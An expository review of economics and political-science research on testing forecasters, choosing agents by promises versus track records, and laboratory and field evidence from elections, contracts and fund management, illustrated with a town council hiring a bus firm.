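The natural test of a forecaster is calibration. On the days when he gives a 70% chance of ice, ice should form about 70% of the time, and the same should hold for every other probability he uses. *Calibeating: Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game* measures the error as the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the day's forecast and the actual frequency of ice on all days with that forecast. If ice formed on only half of his 70% days, each of those days has a squared difference of $(0.7-0.5)^2=0.04$. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run.

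A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also be well calibrated. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a weaker test, which only requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency of ice. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, he compares the sum of his past forecasts, counting 100% as one day, with the number of icy days so far. He says 100% if the sum is lower and 0% if it is higher. The two totals always differ by exactly half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast is half a percentage point away from the frequency of ice, whatever the weather was.

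A calibration test would expose this trick, since there may have been no ice on many of his 100% days. But any predictable rule can fail the test. If the roads happen to stay clear whenever he says 50% or more and freeze whenever he says less, his forecasts will be badly wrong. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that he can avoid this by randomising. Suppose ice has been too frequent on his 40% days and too rare on his 50% days. He picks one of the two figures at random, with the odds set so that ice and clear roads would do his record equally little harm. The weather can't depend on a draw he hasn't made yet, so in the long run he is calibrated to within the gap between the figures he uses.

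*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) builds on a method in which a principal makes its own calibrated forecasts and sets an agent's contract as if they were true. Under certain assumptions about how the agent learns, the principal does nearly as well as it would have with any fixed policy from a given set. The computation needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible states, so the paper replaces it with a weaker property that requires much less computation.

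A better test based on the record would not solve the council's problem. In 2003 Sandroni proved that if a test is likely to pass a perfectly informed forecaster, an ignorant forecaster can also be likely to pass, whatever happens, by randomising his forecasts. Shmaya extended this result in 2008 to essentially every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, however long the record.

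The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and the weather. If the forecaster knew the probabilities behind the weather, he could pass by announcing them. A minimax theorem shows that he can do equally well moving first, so there must be a single random mixture of forecasts that passes whatever the weather. The argument proves that this mixture exists but, unlike Foster and Vohra's method, doesn't show the forecaster how to find it. For this reason, Fortnow and Vohra could design a test that would take too much computation to cheat.

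The forecaster also has to know how the council will judge him, because no single trick can beat every possible test. But drawing the test at random does not protect the council if he knows the odds of each test.

### Asking for the whole theory

The council can require a complete theory before the winter starts, rather than a single forecast each morning. The theory gives the chance of ice after every possible sequence of icy and clear days. For ten days this means 1,023 forecasts, only ten of which can be checked against the weather. For example, the forecast "if there is ice tomorrow, there will probably be ice the day after" can't be tested if tomorrow is clear.

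Olszewski and Sandroni call a test future-independent if it ignores all forecasts about events that have not happened. Their main result is that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test that an informed one would be likely to pass. So the council gains nothing by demanding the full theory if it grades only the ten forecasts for the winters that happened. It also has to use the theory's forecasts for the other possible winters.

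The first test known to escape manipulation, by Dekel and Feinberg, was a pure existence proof that relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that standard mathematics can neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, gave explicit formulas instead. In simplified form, the council first lists possible weather records so that every possible opening stretch appears somewhere in the list. For record number $i$, it uses the theory to find a number of days long enough that the weather has a probability of at most $1/2^{k+i}$ of matching the record for that long and later departing from it. If this happens with any record on the list, the council rejects the theory. A true theory is rejected with probability at most

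$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^{k+i}}=\frac{1}{2^k}$$

With $k=5$ this is about 3%. If the theory gives a 50% chance of ice every day, the required match is six days for the first record, seven for the second, and so on.

A bluffer can still draw his theory at random. But if the weather follows a listed record for long enough and then departs from it, the council will reject nearly every theory he might have drawn, so he can no longer be sure of passing.

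But that weather may be very unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that the test will probably catch an ignorant forecaster, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth, and they do not recommend the test. They do show how it could help with hiring. Suppose the council pays a forecaster 1 for his theory and fines him 2 if the test rejects it. An informed forecaster expects to gain about 0.94. An ignorant one who judges the deal by its worst case expects to lose 1, so he declines, though a less cautious one might accept.

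A complete plan and an observed record can therefore be more useful together than the record alone. The theorem does not cover a bus firm's winter plan, which is not a theory of probabilities, but the council can use the plan in a similar way. Suppose the firm runs punctual buses through a mild winter with no snow. Its plan for heavy snow calls for forty drivers, but the winter's rotas show that it employs only twenty-five. The council then has good reason to doubt the firm, even though the record contains no failure. It could not have discovered the shortfall if the firm had only announced each week's timetable as the week began.

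### Comparing two forecasters

Hiring a second forecaster can help even without complete theories. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose Anna knows the true probabilities of ice and Ben is bluffing. On the days when she says 70% and he says 30%, ice forms about 70% of the time, so Ben fails even if ice forms on about 30% of all the days when he says 30%. An informed forecaster always passes in the long run, whatever the others do. When one is present, a bluffer can pass only under a topologically small set of weather processes, though these are not necessarily improbable.

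*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) uses a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what actually happened. If Anna said 80% and Ben 50% on each of ten days, and there was ice on eight of them, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.8^8\times0.2^2}{0.5^{10}}\approx6.9$$

in Anna's favour. After thirty days with the same pattern it is about 325. The paper also reports an earlier result that when one forecaster is informed and the other is not, a comparison either identifies the informed one or the two make similar forecasts. In the second case the council loses little by choosing wrongly.

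Both calculations are easy to run on an ordinary record, but they work only if one of the forecasters is informed. If both are bluffing, the likelihood ratio can only show whose guesses turned out better, and a council that always hires the winner may end up with the better of two bad forecasters.

### Dismissal without a diagnosis

The council may not need to know whether a forecaster is informed, as long as it makes good decisions about gritting the roads. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, compare the council's results with what it would have achieved by its usual routine. The forecaster chooses an initial grace period during which the council cannot dismiss him. After that, the council dismisses him permanently as soon as its average result, less his pay, falls below what the routine would have given. While he stays, the council pays him enough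 to match his next-best job, plus a small share of its gains.

If both sides care equally about all future periods, this contract gives the council almost the full value of an informed forecaster and leaves it almost no worse off if the forecaster is ignorant. A bluffer can keep the job only while the council does at least as well as it would have done without him.

The result is weaker if the council cares more about this winter than later ones. For any fixed discount factor below 1, no set of contracts achieves both aims exactly. As the discount factor approaches 1, the council can come arbitrarily close, but only if it can bring back a forecaster it has dismissed. If he has moved away or lost touch with local conditions, the guarantee fails even for a very patient council.

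## Laboratory experiments with human subjects

These results all rely on assumptions about how agents and principals behave, and these are hard to test in elections. Someone who votes against a corrupt mayor may want to punish him or may expect the challenger to be more honest, and the vote looks the same either way. Nobody can observe how honest the mayor was to begin with, or what the same voters would have done under another rule.

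In a laboratory, the researcher can set the agents' types, either by making all agents identical or by paying some of them to want what the principal wants. She can show principals exactly what an agent did, or hide it. She can assign groups to rules at random, so that differences between the groups come from the rules rather than from the kind of town that adopts them. The drawback is that the agents are usually students, and the office they compete for is worth a few euros.

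### Adding promises to a record

Feltovich and Giovannoni (2015), in *Selection vs. accountability*, came closest to testing the two designs together. In each period of their game, an official decided how much of a common fund to take for himself, and the voters shared what was left. The voters learned how much he had taken and then chose whether he or a random challenger would be the official in the next period. Feltovich and Giovannoni varied the discount factor and whether candidates could make costless, non-binding promises about how they would behave if elected.

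Without promises, voters know what the incumbent did but nothing about what the challenger intends, so their selection is almost purely retrospective. This resembles Barro's model more than the bus town, because voters see what the official took instead of inferring it from late buses. As in Klingelhöfer's model, an official who cares more about the future should take less. Experimenters often create a discount factor by ending the game at random. If there is a 75% chance of another period, a subject should value next period's earnings at 75% of today's.

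Officials took less when the discount factor was higher. Other things equal, an official who took a given amount was also more likely to lose re-election. A cut-off rule would produce the same pattern. Voters can insist on a stricter standard when the official has more to lose, and these voters apparently did.

Allowing promises had the same two effects. The model that Feltovich and Giovannoni tested predicts this, but the result is not obvious, since an opportunist can promise anything. One likely reason is that voters could now compare the incumbent's record with a rival's promises. A council that knows its bus firm pockets 20% of the maintenance money may keep the firm if it knows nothing about the alternative, but will be less inclined to if a rival promises to pocket only 10%.

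Voters rewarded candidates who promised to take less, but they still considered the record. They also punished officials who broke their promises. A promise gave voters a second way to use the record, because they could compare what an official took with what he had promised to take. These subjects seem to have used promises as the shared standard that Aragonès and colleagues describe.

Candidates who promised to take less tended to do so, but the correlation was weak, so a voter could learn only a little about which candidate would take less by comparing their promises. This suggests that promises reduced officials' takings more by disciplining whoever won than by helping voters choose the better candidate, since every winner, honest or not, had a promise to live up to and a rival who could make a better one. A council that puts little faith in bids might therefore still ask its current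 firm to bid again at each renewal, because the bid sets a standard for the next review.

The experiment does not show what would happen if voters could not see what the official took. An official who broke his word could then blame bad luck, and voters who punished him would also punish some officials who had kept their word. It is also hard to tell why officials kept their promises when they did, since they may have feared losing votes or disliked lying.

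### Promises without a next election

Experimenters can separate these motives by removing the next election. Corazzini, Kube and colleagues did this with 210 students at the University of Bonn in *Elections and Deceptions*. Each group of two candidates and five voters played one anonymous round. Each candidate promised to hand over part of a budget of 450 tokens, worth €18, for the voters to share equally. The voters elected one candidate, who could then hand over as much or as little as she liked. A purely selfish winner would keep everything, whatever she had promised.

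In some groups a die replaced the vote, and in others the voters had to choose without hearing any promises.

| How the group chose | Average promise | Average amount handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Vote after promises | 325 | 197 |
| Die after promises | 165 | 76 |
| Vote without promises | – | 41 |

Both candidates decided what they would hand over before they knew who had won, and the averages include the losers, so the differences can't come from voters picking the generous candidates. Candidates delivered about 60% of what they had promised, with or without a vote. The vote made them compete, so they promised twice as much and gave more. Without promises, the vote didn't significantly change what voters got, which was 41 tokens after a vote and 76 after a die roll.

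Corazzini and colleagues explain this by a cost of lying that grows with the size of the lie. If a candidate promised $P$, hands over $S$ and won $k$ of the $n$ votes, her discomfort is worth

$$\theta\,\frac{k}{n}\,\frac{(P-S)^2}{2P}$$

where $\theta$ measures how much she minds. She holds tokens back until one more would cause her as much discomfort as it is worth, so she delivers the fraction

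$$\frac{S}{P}=1-\frac{n}{\theta k}$$

of her promise. With $\theta=2.5$, she delivers 60% if everyone voted for her and a third if three of the five did.

The candidates gave more when they won a larger share of the vote. On average they handed over 247 tokens if they won all five votes, 193 if they won four and 151 if they won three. Most of this difference disappeared when a die decided the same percentages, which then did not reflect the voters' trust. The amounts were 88, 76 and 63. In a further experiment, winners decided how much to give after learning the result. Those with all three votes gave 224 tokens, and those with two gave 163.

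Voters judged promised amounts fairly shrewdly. They expected more from candidates who promised more, but only up to about 375 tokens, and they trusted larger promises less. A winner who hands over 375 tokens gives each voter 75 and keeps 75 from the budget, so a candidate motivated by fairness would give roughly that much at most. Voters were less shrewd about the short messages that candidates could send with their promises. A statement of intent in a message raised voters' expectations and won votes, although the messages were unrelated to how much the candidates gave.

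Geng, Weiss and Wolff (2011), in *The Limited Power of Voting to Limit Power*, doubt that a dislike of lying is the explanation. They ran a similar game with 450 students in China and Germany. The winner had 100 points, and for each point he gave up, three citizens received one point each. In the sessions with promises, all held in China, either the citizens elected the winner or a computer drew one at random. Elected winners had promised 52 points and gave 34, while random winners had promised 50 and gave 25. If people simply disliked breaking their word, similar promises should have led to similar gifts.

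Geng and colleagues think guilt is a better explanation. A winner who believes that the citizens counted on his promise feels bad about letting them down. Elected winners who had promised more thought that the citizens expected more, and this link was much weaker among winners drawn at random. But the support for guilt is limited. Elected winners correctly guessed that the citizens expected about 41 points, yet gave them 34. The difference between 34 and 25 is also only weakly significant, with twenty groups on each side.

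The two accounts overlap. In the formula of Corazzini and colleagues, a lie hurts the liar more when more people voted for them, which is hard to distinguish from guilt about disappointing those voters. Guilt does not easily explain why the randomly chosen winners in their experiment delivered as large a share of their promises as the elected ones. Both accounts suggest that a firm will take its promise to a council more seriously if it knows that the promise won it the contract. The council could name the decisive promises in the award letter, which would cost almost nothing.

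In other sessions, Geng and colleagues had candidates describe themselves instead of making promises, by choosing three words from a list that included "optimistic", "diligent" and "fond of traveling". Elected winners then gave less on average than randomly chosen ones (30 points against 35 in China and 38 against 50 in Germany), but neither difference was significant. Geng and colleagues suggest that people who win on personality may feel entitled to the money. A council that chooses a firm because it likes the managers should therefore not expect them to keep the engines serviced out of gratitude.

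If opportunists in the bus town did 60% of the work they promised, and the chance of a good year rose in proportion, an opportunist's chance of a good year would be 0.64 instead of 0.4, and the town's would rise from 0.52 to about 0.69. This would be a large gain from promises that no court enforces. But the laboratory result may not carry over to bus firms, because the students in Bonn made their promises personally and kept or broke them within the hour, while a firm's engineers may never have read its bid.

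### Choosing people by what they did before

A record can help a group choose even its first leader if the candidates have done something similar elsewhere. Hamman, Weber and Woon tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, with 216 subjects, mostly students from two universities in Pittsburgh. In groups of nine, each person received 100 tokens per period and could pay any number into a common account. Each token paid in earned 0.15 tokens for every member. If everyone paid in all their tokens, each earned 135, but any individual earned more by keeping their own tokens.

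For five periods everyone decided alone how much to contribute, and average contributions fell from about 45% of the tokens to 15%. Four groups continued this way, and their average contribution fell to about 1% by the twentieth period. Sixteen other groups elected one member each period to decide how much everyone had to contribute. Before voting, they saw each member's average contribution in the first five periods. Their average contribution then stayed above 85%.

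An elected member could cheat by making the other eight contribute everything while she contributed nothing, which earned her 220 tokens and each of the others 120. Elected members did this in only 7% of decisions, and in 73% they made everyone contribute in full. Groups re-elected 93% of those who chose full contributions but only 30% of those who cheated this way.

The threat of dismissal can't explain much of this good conduct. A cheat who lost her place to somebody honest would earn 135 in the next period, the same as if she had behaved well and stayed. Unless her cheating led others to cheat too, she had little to lose. Hamman and colleagues conclude that the groups did well mainly by choosing the right people and removing the wrong ones.

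| Elected member's rank in the first five periods | Full contributions from all | Elected member alone pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest contributor | 78% | 2% |
| Middle | 85% | 7% |
| Lowest contributor | 17% | 24% |

The early record was mostly useful for ruling out the lowest contributor. The highest contributors did no better in office than those in the middle. Ten of the sixteen groups chose their highest contributor at the first election, but the two least successful groups chose their lowest. Hamman and colleagues think the order of names may partly explain this, since subjects voted disproportionately for whoever appeared first on the screen.

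During the first five periods, the Pittsburgh subjects knew that a second part would follow but not what it would involve, so selfish subjects had no reason to build up a good reputation for the election. A bus firm's record rarely has this advantage. In the two-year example of the bus town, the council learns nothing from the first year if opportunists work in order to win the second. A council could look for similar evidence in work that a firm did before it thought of bidding.

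Ferejohn's divided principal also appeared in these groups. In one group, the elected member proposed that five people contribute nothing while the other four contributed everything, and pointed out that she would always win the vote by five to four. Four others agreed. Each member of such a majority earns 160 tokens, more than under full contributions, while each member of the minority earns 60. People who imposed such arrangements won re-election 60% of the time. A good re-election record may therefore show only that an agent has served enough of the voters to win.

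When members could choose whether to come under the elected leader's authority, few did so unless they could talk beforehand, even though they could dismiss the leader. Groups contributed 11% of their tokens without discussion and 60% with it, and half of the groups that could talk contributed fully for most of the game.

### Punishing when it costs something

Hamman's groups lost nothing by dismissing a cheat, because her successor was likely to be better. Fearon's argument concerns a harder case, where the misbehaving incumbent is still the best candidate for the future. In 2016, researchers tested this case with 345 students at a German university. An incumbent divided 120 taler, the laboratory currency, between herself and three voters, who then chose between her and a challenger. The winner received 140 taler. In half of the sessions, each voter also got 10 taler more if the incumbent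 won. Subjects met new partners in every round, so in these sessions a voter who considered only future payoffs would prefer the incumbent, whatever she had done.

Many voters punished the incumbent anyway. If she kept all 120 taler, 4% of voters supported her without the bonus and 15% with it. No incumbent who kept everything won re-election in either kind of session. The bonus mattered more when the incumbent had been moderately greedy. The last two columns of the table give the sum of what she kept and the expected value of the prize for winning.

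| Incumbent's choice | Re-elected, no bonus | Re-elected, bonus | Expected taler, no bonus | Expected taler, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 120 | 0% | 0% | 120 | 120 |
| Keeps 60, gives 30 to two voters | 20% | 41% | 88 | 117 |
| Keeps 30, gives 30 to each voter | 70% | 97% | 128 | 166 |

An incumbent who gave everything away could earn at most 140. With the bonus, she did better by keeping 30. Incumbents seem to have understood this, because the share who gave away the whole budget fell from 45% to 28%. But they mostly switched to keeping part of the money, and the average amount they gave to voters fell only from 91 taler to 88. An incumbent who was the better choice for the future could get away with only small abuses.

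The bonus was small, and an individual voter lost it only if her own vote changed the result. With three voters, she could often punish the incumbent without losing the bonus. The researchers tested whether the bonus had more influence on voters who thought their vote was decisive, and found no sign that it did, so the low risk of losing it is probably not the whole explanation. A council that decides as one body would lose the full bonus each time it punished an incumbent, and no voter in this experiment faced that situation.

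Voters may also value punishment for its own sake. Blumenthal and Nunnari (2024), in *Reciprocity and Democratic Accountability*, model voters who want competent politicians but also like to reward fair actions and punish unfair ones. Such voters can make believable threats that purely forward-looking voters could not. In their model, whether making the politician's effort more visible helps depends on how voters feel about reciprocity.

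Jonathan Woon had already found something similar in 2012, in an experiment where politicians differed in type and voters had reason to look for the right one. *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014) reports that voters focused more on holding politicians accountable for past performance than on selecting the better type, as rational choice theory implies they should. People's apparent tendency to judge agents retrospectively makes their threats more credible than the theory suggests, but it can also lead them to dismiss the better agent.

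### Misjudging what the record means

Woon's 2014 experiment implemented Maskin and Tirole's model of pandering, in which voters see an official's decision before they learn its results. Re-election was worth more to officials than getting the policy they preferred, so in theory they should all have made the popular choice.

Voters re-elected officials who made the popular choice more often, but they also favoured incumbents in general, which weakened the incentive to pander. Most officials missed the remaining incentive and chose the policy they preferred, although pandering would have earned them more on average, and only a few took advantage of the voters. The lack of pandering helped the voters, who do better in this game without it.

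It would be risky to rely on such luck with professional agents. Students who have just read the rules may not notice that pandering would help them get chosen, but a firm that depends on winning contracts has a strong incentive to learn what the council likes to see. The few sophisticated subjects may therefore predict a bus firm's behavior better than the majority do.

Woon also let voters choose between keeping the election, appointing an official they could never dismiss, and deciding directly without knowing which policy was right. The permanent official would have given them the highest expected payoff, because he was more likely to share their aims than the popular policy was to be right. Many voters still kept the election or chose to decide for themselves. The results were similar whether Woon described the game in economic or abstract terms, so loyalty to democracy is not an obvious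 explanation. Keeping the election was probably a smaller mistake than the theory implies, because the argument against it depends on officials pandering, and most did not.

People can also misjudge results they have seen for themselves. Woon cites several studies of systematic errors in how voters evaluate outcomes, including a 2012 study by Huber, Hill and Lenz. Their subjects watched a simulated allocator and decided whether to keep or replace it. Recent results, luck and the framing of the decision influenced their choices, which should have depended on the allocator's overall performance.

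Giving too much weight to recent results can lead to bad choices. If opportunists in the bus town always shirk, a firm with three good years followed by a bad one is a good type with probability 0.53, while a firm with three bad years followed by a good one is a good type with probability 0.03. A council that considers only the latest year would replace the first firm and keep the second. Firms that expected this would also have little reason to work until shortly before the review. The council would avoid this mistake if it recorded each year's result and weighted all years equally, provided that the firm still has the same owners and managers.

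Choosing agents by their promises still requires judgement. Voters in the Bonn experiment gave credit for friendly statements of intent that were unrelated to generosity, much as Huber, Hill and Lenz's subjects responded to luck. An agent usually has more control over its statements than over its luck.

### Small stakes and clear evidence

Promises made the greatest difference where voters had no record and no later chance to punish. In Bonn they raised the amount voters received from 41 tokens to 197, still less than half of the budget. The elected leaders in Pittsburgh came much closer to the best outcome for their groups, but they had an easier choice, because full contributions also benefited the leader who imposed them, while a winner in Bonn lost every token she handed over. So the two results don't show that a record works better than a promise. The game of Feltovich and Giovannoni,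 where both were available, suggests that they work better together when principals can check one against the other.

Most of these experiments made the record unusually easy to read. Voters saw how much an official took, or what an elected member made each person pay. The groups in Pittsburgh could recognise and remove a cheat after one period, but the bus council may need many years to find a good firm because it sees only whether a year went well. Noise in the results also makes a broken promise harder to detect, so a council should expect either design to work less well than it did in the laboratory.

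The money at stake was small. A winner in Bonn who had promised 325 tokens could gain €13 by breaking her promise completely, and a cheat in Pittsburgh gained about 43 cents per period. Behaviour with larger sums would depend on how the discomfort of breaking a promise changes with the money involved. In the formula of Corazzini and colleagues, the discomfort grows in proportion to the money, so a candidate delivers the same share of her promise whatever the sum. If the discomfort is instead equivalent to losing a fixed amount, say €20, the same person would keep every promise in Bonn but break one if she could gain €1 million by doing so. Corazzini and colleagues did not vary the stakes, so their results fit both possibilities.

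Short games probably affect the two designs differently. Corazzini and colleagues and Geng and colleagues excluded future elections to isolate the effect of conscience. A real firm usually hopes to bid again, which gives it a further reason to keep its word. But short games also give agents little time to discover how to exploit a rule, and most of Woon's officials failed to do so. A firm that faces the same review every year has much longer to learn.

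The candidates in these experiments had not sought the job, either. The researchers assigned the roles, mostly at random, so the candidates were about as honest as the other students in the room. Corazzini and colleagues cite evidence that students are, if anything, less generous than other groups, and suggest letting subjects decide whether to run. Letting candidates choose could matter a great deal in the bus town, because a contract that is easy to skim money from will appeal most to firms that intend to do so.

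## Evidence from elections, public contracts and fund management

Studies of mayors, contractors and fund managers avoid the main weaknesses of laboratory experiments, because these agents chose to seek their jobs and have much more to lose than a few euros. However, researchers can rarely control how a principal chooses. Hart and Matthews point out that in elections, nobody assigns good and bad times to governments at random, so researchers usually cannot separate what an incumbent contributed from what would have happened anyway.

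Most field studies observe agents under only one method of selection. The clearest exception is a study of an Italian electricity company that first chose contractors by their bids alone and later considered their track records too.

### Do parties keep their promises?

Election promises tell voters little about what the winner will do unless winners tend to keep them. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, checked over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in ten European countries, Canada and the United States. They counted only pledges specific enough for a researcher to test whether the government had fulfilled them.

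Most parties that entered government fulfilled a large share of their pledges. Parties that governed alone fulfilled the largest share, whether or not they had a majority in parliament. In coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if the party that made it held the post of prime minister, or if another governing party had made a similar pledge. The ideological distance between the partners made no difference.

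A fulfilled pledge does not prove that the promise had any effect, because some policies are so uncontroversial that any government would adopt them. The pledges of opposition parties give a rough idea of how often this happens, since those parties have no power to carry them out. Governments fulfilled some of these pledges, but substantially fewer than their own. The difference suggests that a voter who compares platforms learns something about what each party would do.

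A party that promises the policy it already prefers will keep its word without any discipline, so the share of pledges fulfilled does not show that promises bind parties. The promises that matter most for choosing an agent are the ones it would later like to break, and this measure does not distinguish them from the rest. A party can also improve its rate by promising less. Thomson and colleagues recognise that parties may make more modest pledges when they expect obstacles, in which case sharing power hinders parties more than the rates suggest.

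Citizens are more pessimistic than these results warrant. In 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. But people can often tell correctly whether a party kept a specific promise, according to a summary of the research for the American Journal of Political Science. A council that asks a bus firm's previous customers for references should therefore probably ask whether the firm kept a specific promise, such as running a Sunday service, rather than whether it was reliable.

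### Telling voters what candidates promised

The pledge study shows what parties did with their promises, but not whether voters used them. In *Making policies matter*, Cruz, Keefer and colleagues (2021) tested this in seven Philippine municipalities during the 2016 mayoral elections. Campaigns there seldom include policies, and candidates often buy votes.

Before the election, the researchers asked every candidate to divide the mayor's discretionary budget among ten areas, such as health, education and agriculture. Each candidate placed 20 tokens on a worksheet, and each token stood for 5% of the budget. Candidates in 2013 had done the same exercise, so the researchers also had the incumbent mayors' earlier promises.

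In the last week of the campaign, volunteers from a non-partisan organisation took flyers to every household they could reach in randomly chosen villages. In 54 villages, the flyer showed the promises for 2016. In another 50, households received that flyer and the one from 2013. A further 54 villages received no flyers. After the election, the researchers interviewed 3,476 voters, who marked a copy of the ballot and sealed it in an envelope.

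The flyers made voters more likely to choose the candidate whose plans were closer to their own preferences. For each standard deviation by which the mayor's plans were closer to a voter's preferences than the challenger's were, support for the mayor rose by 3 to 4 percentage points more among voters who had received a flyer than among those who had not. The effect was modest, but it appeared even though candidates had no legal obligation to do what they told the researchers.

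The 2013 flyer let voters compare old promises with what the mayor had built since. It raised support for the mayor by about 13 points more in villages where she had largely kept her promises than where she had not. Voters in villages where she had largely kept them also came to see her as more honest and more capable. The 2016 flyer on its own had no such effect. These voters judged the mayor's record against her old promises, much as the laboratory subjects of Feltovich and Giovannoni did. Unlike those subjects, they did not clearly punish broken promises. Support for mayors who had broken theirs fell by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

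The experiment provides stronger evidence about the flyers than about the promises. The researchers assigned flyers at random, but mayors chose where to keep their promises, and those villages may have differed from the others in other ways. The result held when the researchers adjusted for the number of projects in each village. However, it depends on which projects villagers remembered, and it covers only six mayors because the researchers left out one municipality whose mayor had lost his post halfway through the term.

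Voters with a political link to the mayor, such as a family tie, hardly responded to the flyers. Cruz and colleagues also estimate that candidates get more votes for their money by buying them than by distributing this information, which may be why candidates do not print such flyers. A council awarding a contract can get such information more easily, by requiring every bidder to fill in the same form and consulting the incumbent's old form when the contract comes up for renewal.

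### What re-election does to governors

The Philippine study varied what voters knew, but the mayors faced re-election in every village. Aruoba and colleagues studied how the prospect of re-election affects an agent, using 93 periods in office by governors of US states with a two-term limit, nearly all between 1978 and 2014. They measured performance by approval, the share of people with an opinion who called the governor "excellent" or "good".

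An obvious way to test whether elections improve governors' performance is to compare first terms, when a governor can run again, with second terms, when he cannot. Aruoba and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. However, elections can improve both terms, because the prospect of re-election disciplines governors in their first term and voters remove some of the bad governors before the second. If the two improvements are similar in size, the comparison will not detect either.

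Aruoba and colleagues therefore fitted a model with good types and opportunists, like those in the bus town. They estimate that 52% of governors are good types, and that hard work raises a governor's expected approval from about 43% to 64%. The chance of a second term makes 27% of the opportunists work hard in their first. The table shows what these estimates imply.

| | Governors who work | Average approval |
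|---|---|---|
| Re-election impossible for everyone | 52% | 54.1% |
| First of two terms | 65% | 56.7% |
| Second of two terms | 60% | 55.6% |

Re-election raises approval by 2.6 points in the first term and 1.5 in the second. There are too few governors to distinguish this difference of about one point from zero.

According to the model, a two-term limit makes voters 4.2% better off than a one-term limit, and about two thirds of the gain comes from discipline. The trade-off between discipline and sorting also appears here and reduces the benefit of sorting by about 30%.

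Voters would gain little from better information about governors. Even if they could see exactly how hard a governor worked, only 42% of opportunists would work hard in their first term, and voters would gain just 0.5%. Hard work raises a governor's chance of re-election from 45% to 72%, so many lazy governors win re-election and many diligent ones lose for reasons unrelated to their performance. If voters could see effort and nothing else affected the election, every opportunist would work hard in the first term and voters would gain 4.8%. A council that pays for more inspections of its bus firm will similarly gain little if it keeps renewing the contract because the managers are pleasant.

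The weakest part of the study is its measure of performance. Approval ratings come from the same public that votes, so a governor who is good at looking busy will count as a good governor. The ratings do reflect real conditions, since approval is about 3 points lower when unemployment is one point higher, but governors have limited control over unemployment. The comparison with a one-term limit comes from the model rather than from states that changed their rules. The study covers only records, because candidates in the model make no promises.

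Aruoba and colleagues describe two natural experiments that depend less on a model. Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) used two episodes in which members of the Argentine Congress received terms of random length, and found that those with longer terms worked harder. This casts doubt on Barro's conclusion that voters should hold elections as often as they can afford. Barro assumes that voters see immediately what a politician spends, but much useful work takes years to produce results, and a legislator who must run again soon may never get credit for it. A bus firm on a one-year contract has a similar reason not to train its drivers.

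Gagliarducci and Nannicini (2013) found that higher pay for Italian mayors improved their performance, mostly because it attracted more competent people, whereas Barro and Ferejohn expected pay to work by giving politicians more to lose. The Italian result suggests that a better-paid contract may help a town chiefly by changing which firms bid.

### When voters reward the wrong work

An agent who wants to be re-elected will do the work that voters notice. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared US election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. A government that followed these incentives would neglect preparation and spend generously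 on relief.

The spending did not go to places at random, so some of the difference may reflect where the money went. But the pattern is what we would expect in the bus town if passengers judge the firm by what they see. They will be grateful when a replacement bus arrives within ten minutes of a breakdown, but will never hear about the engine service that would have prevented it. Philippine mayors appear to understand this. Cruz and colleagues cite research showing that they build more visible infrastructure before elections and claim credit for central government projects.

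The natural remedy is to give voters better information. *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) reports on coordinated trials of this remedy. Research teams planned seven trials in six countries to tell voters how their incumbents had performed. The pooled results gave no evidence that such campaigns changed how people voted overall. Cruz and colleagues describe the results for accountability as mixed.

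Campaigns of this kind usually inform voters shortly before the election, when the incumbent has already done most of the term's work. A trial can therefore measure how voters react to a record, but not how a politician would have behaved if she had known for four years that voters would see it. For this reason, the results don't show that incumbents can safely ignore what voters know.

A small reaction from voters can also be enough to frighten an incumbent. Suppose a mayor expects 51% of the vote if she works and 49% if she shirks. Researchers could easily miss that two-point difference, but it decides whether she keeps her job. But in the seven Philippine municipalities, incumbents won 68.5% of the vote on average, and a mayor with that much support has little to fear from a two-point shift.

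Incumbents may also counteract the information. *Incumbent Advantage, Voter Information and Vote Buying* (Cruz, Keefer and Labonne, 2015) reports on an earlier Philippine trial, run before the 2013 elections, in which flyers improved voters' knowledge but left turnout and vote shares unchanged. However, candidates were more likely to try to buy votes in the villages that had received the flyers. Vote shares may have stayed the same because the money won back voters whom the flyers had put off. The evidence is unsettled, because the 2021 paper describes the same trial as having reduced support for incumbents.

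Cruz and colleagues report that incumbent mayors put more effort into public services after the first flyers. They also report that every candidate agreed to take part in 2016, and that some contacted the organisers to make sure they were included. This suggests that the politicians expected voters to pay attention to the information.

Finally, when the threat of punishment works, agents do little that deserves it. If every mayor worked because she feared exposure, voters would learn from a flyer that their mayor had worked, and few would change their vote. Likewise, a council could go ten years without dismissing a bus firm because the firm believed that poor service would get it dismissed.

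### Pension funds that hire on past returns

Retrospective selection should work better for fund managers than for politicians, because fund managers' results are numbers that anyone can compare with a market benchmark. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal (2008) examined how 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations responsible for pension funds and similar pools of money, hired and dismissed investment firms between 1994 and 2003.

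Sponsors hired managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but on average these managers did not keep beating them. According to LeCompte's summary of a 2006 version of the paper, managers of domestic shares had an excess return of 12.0% before a sponsor hired them and 0.7% afterwards.

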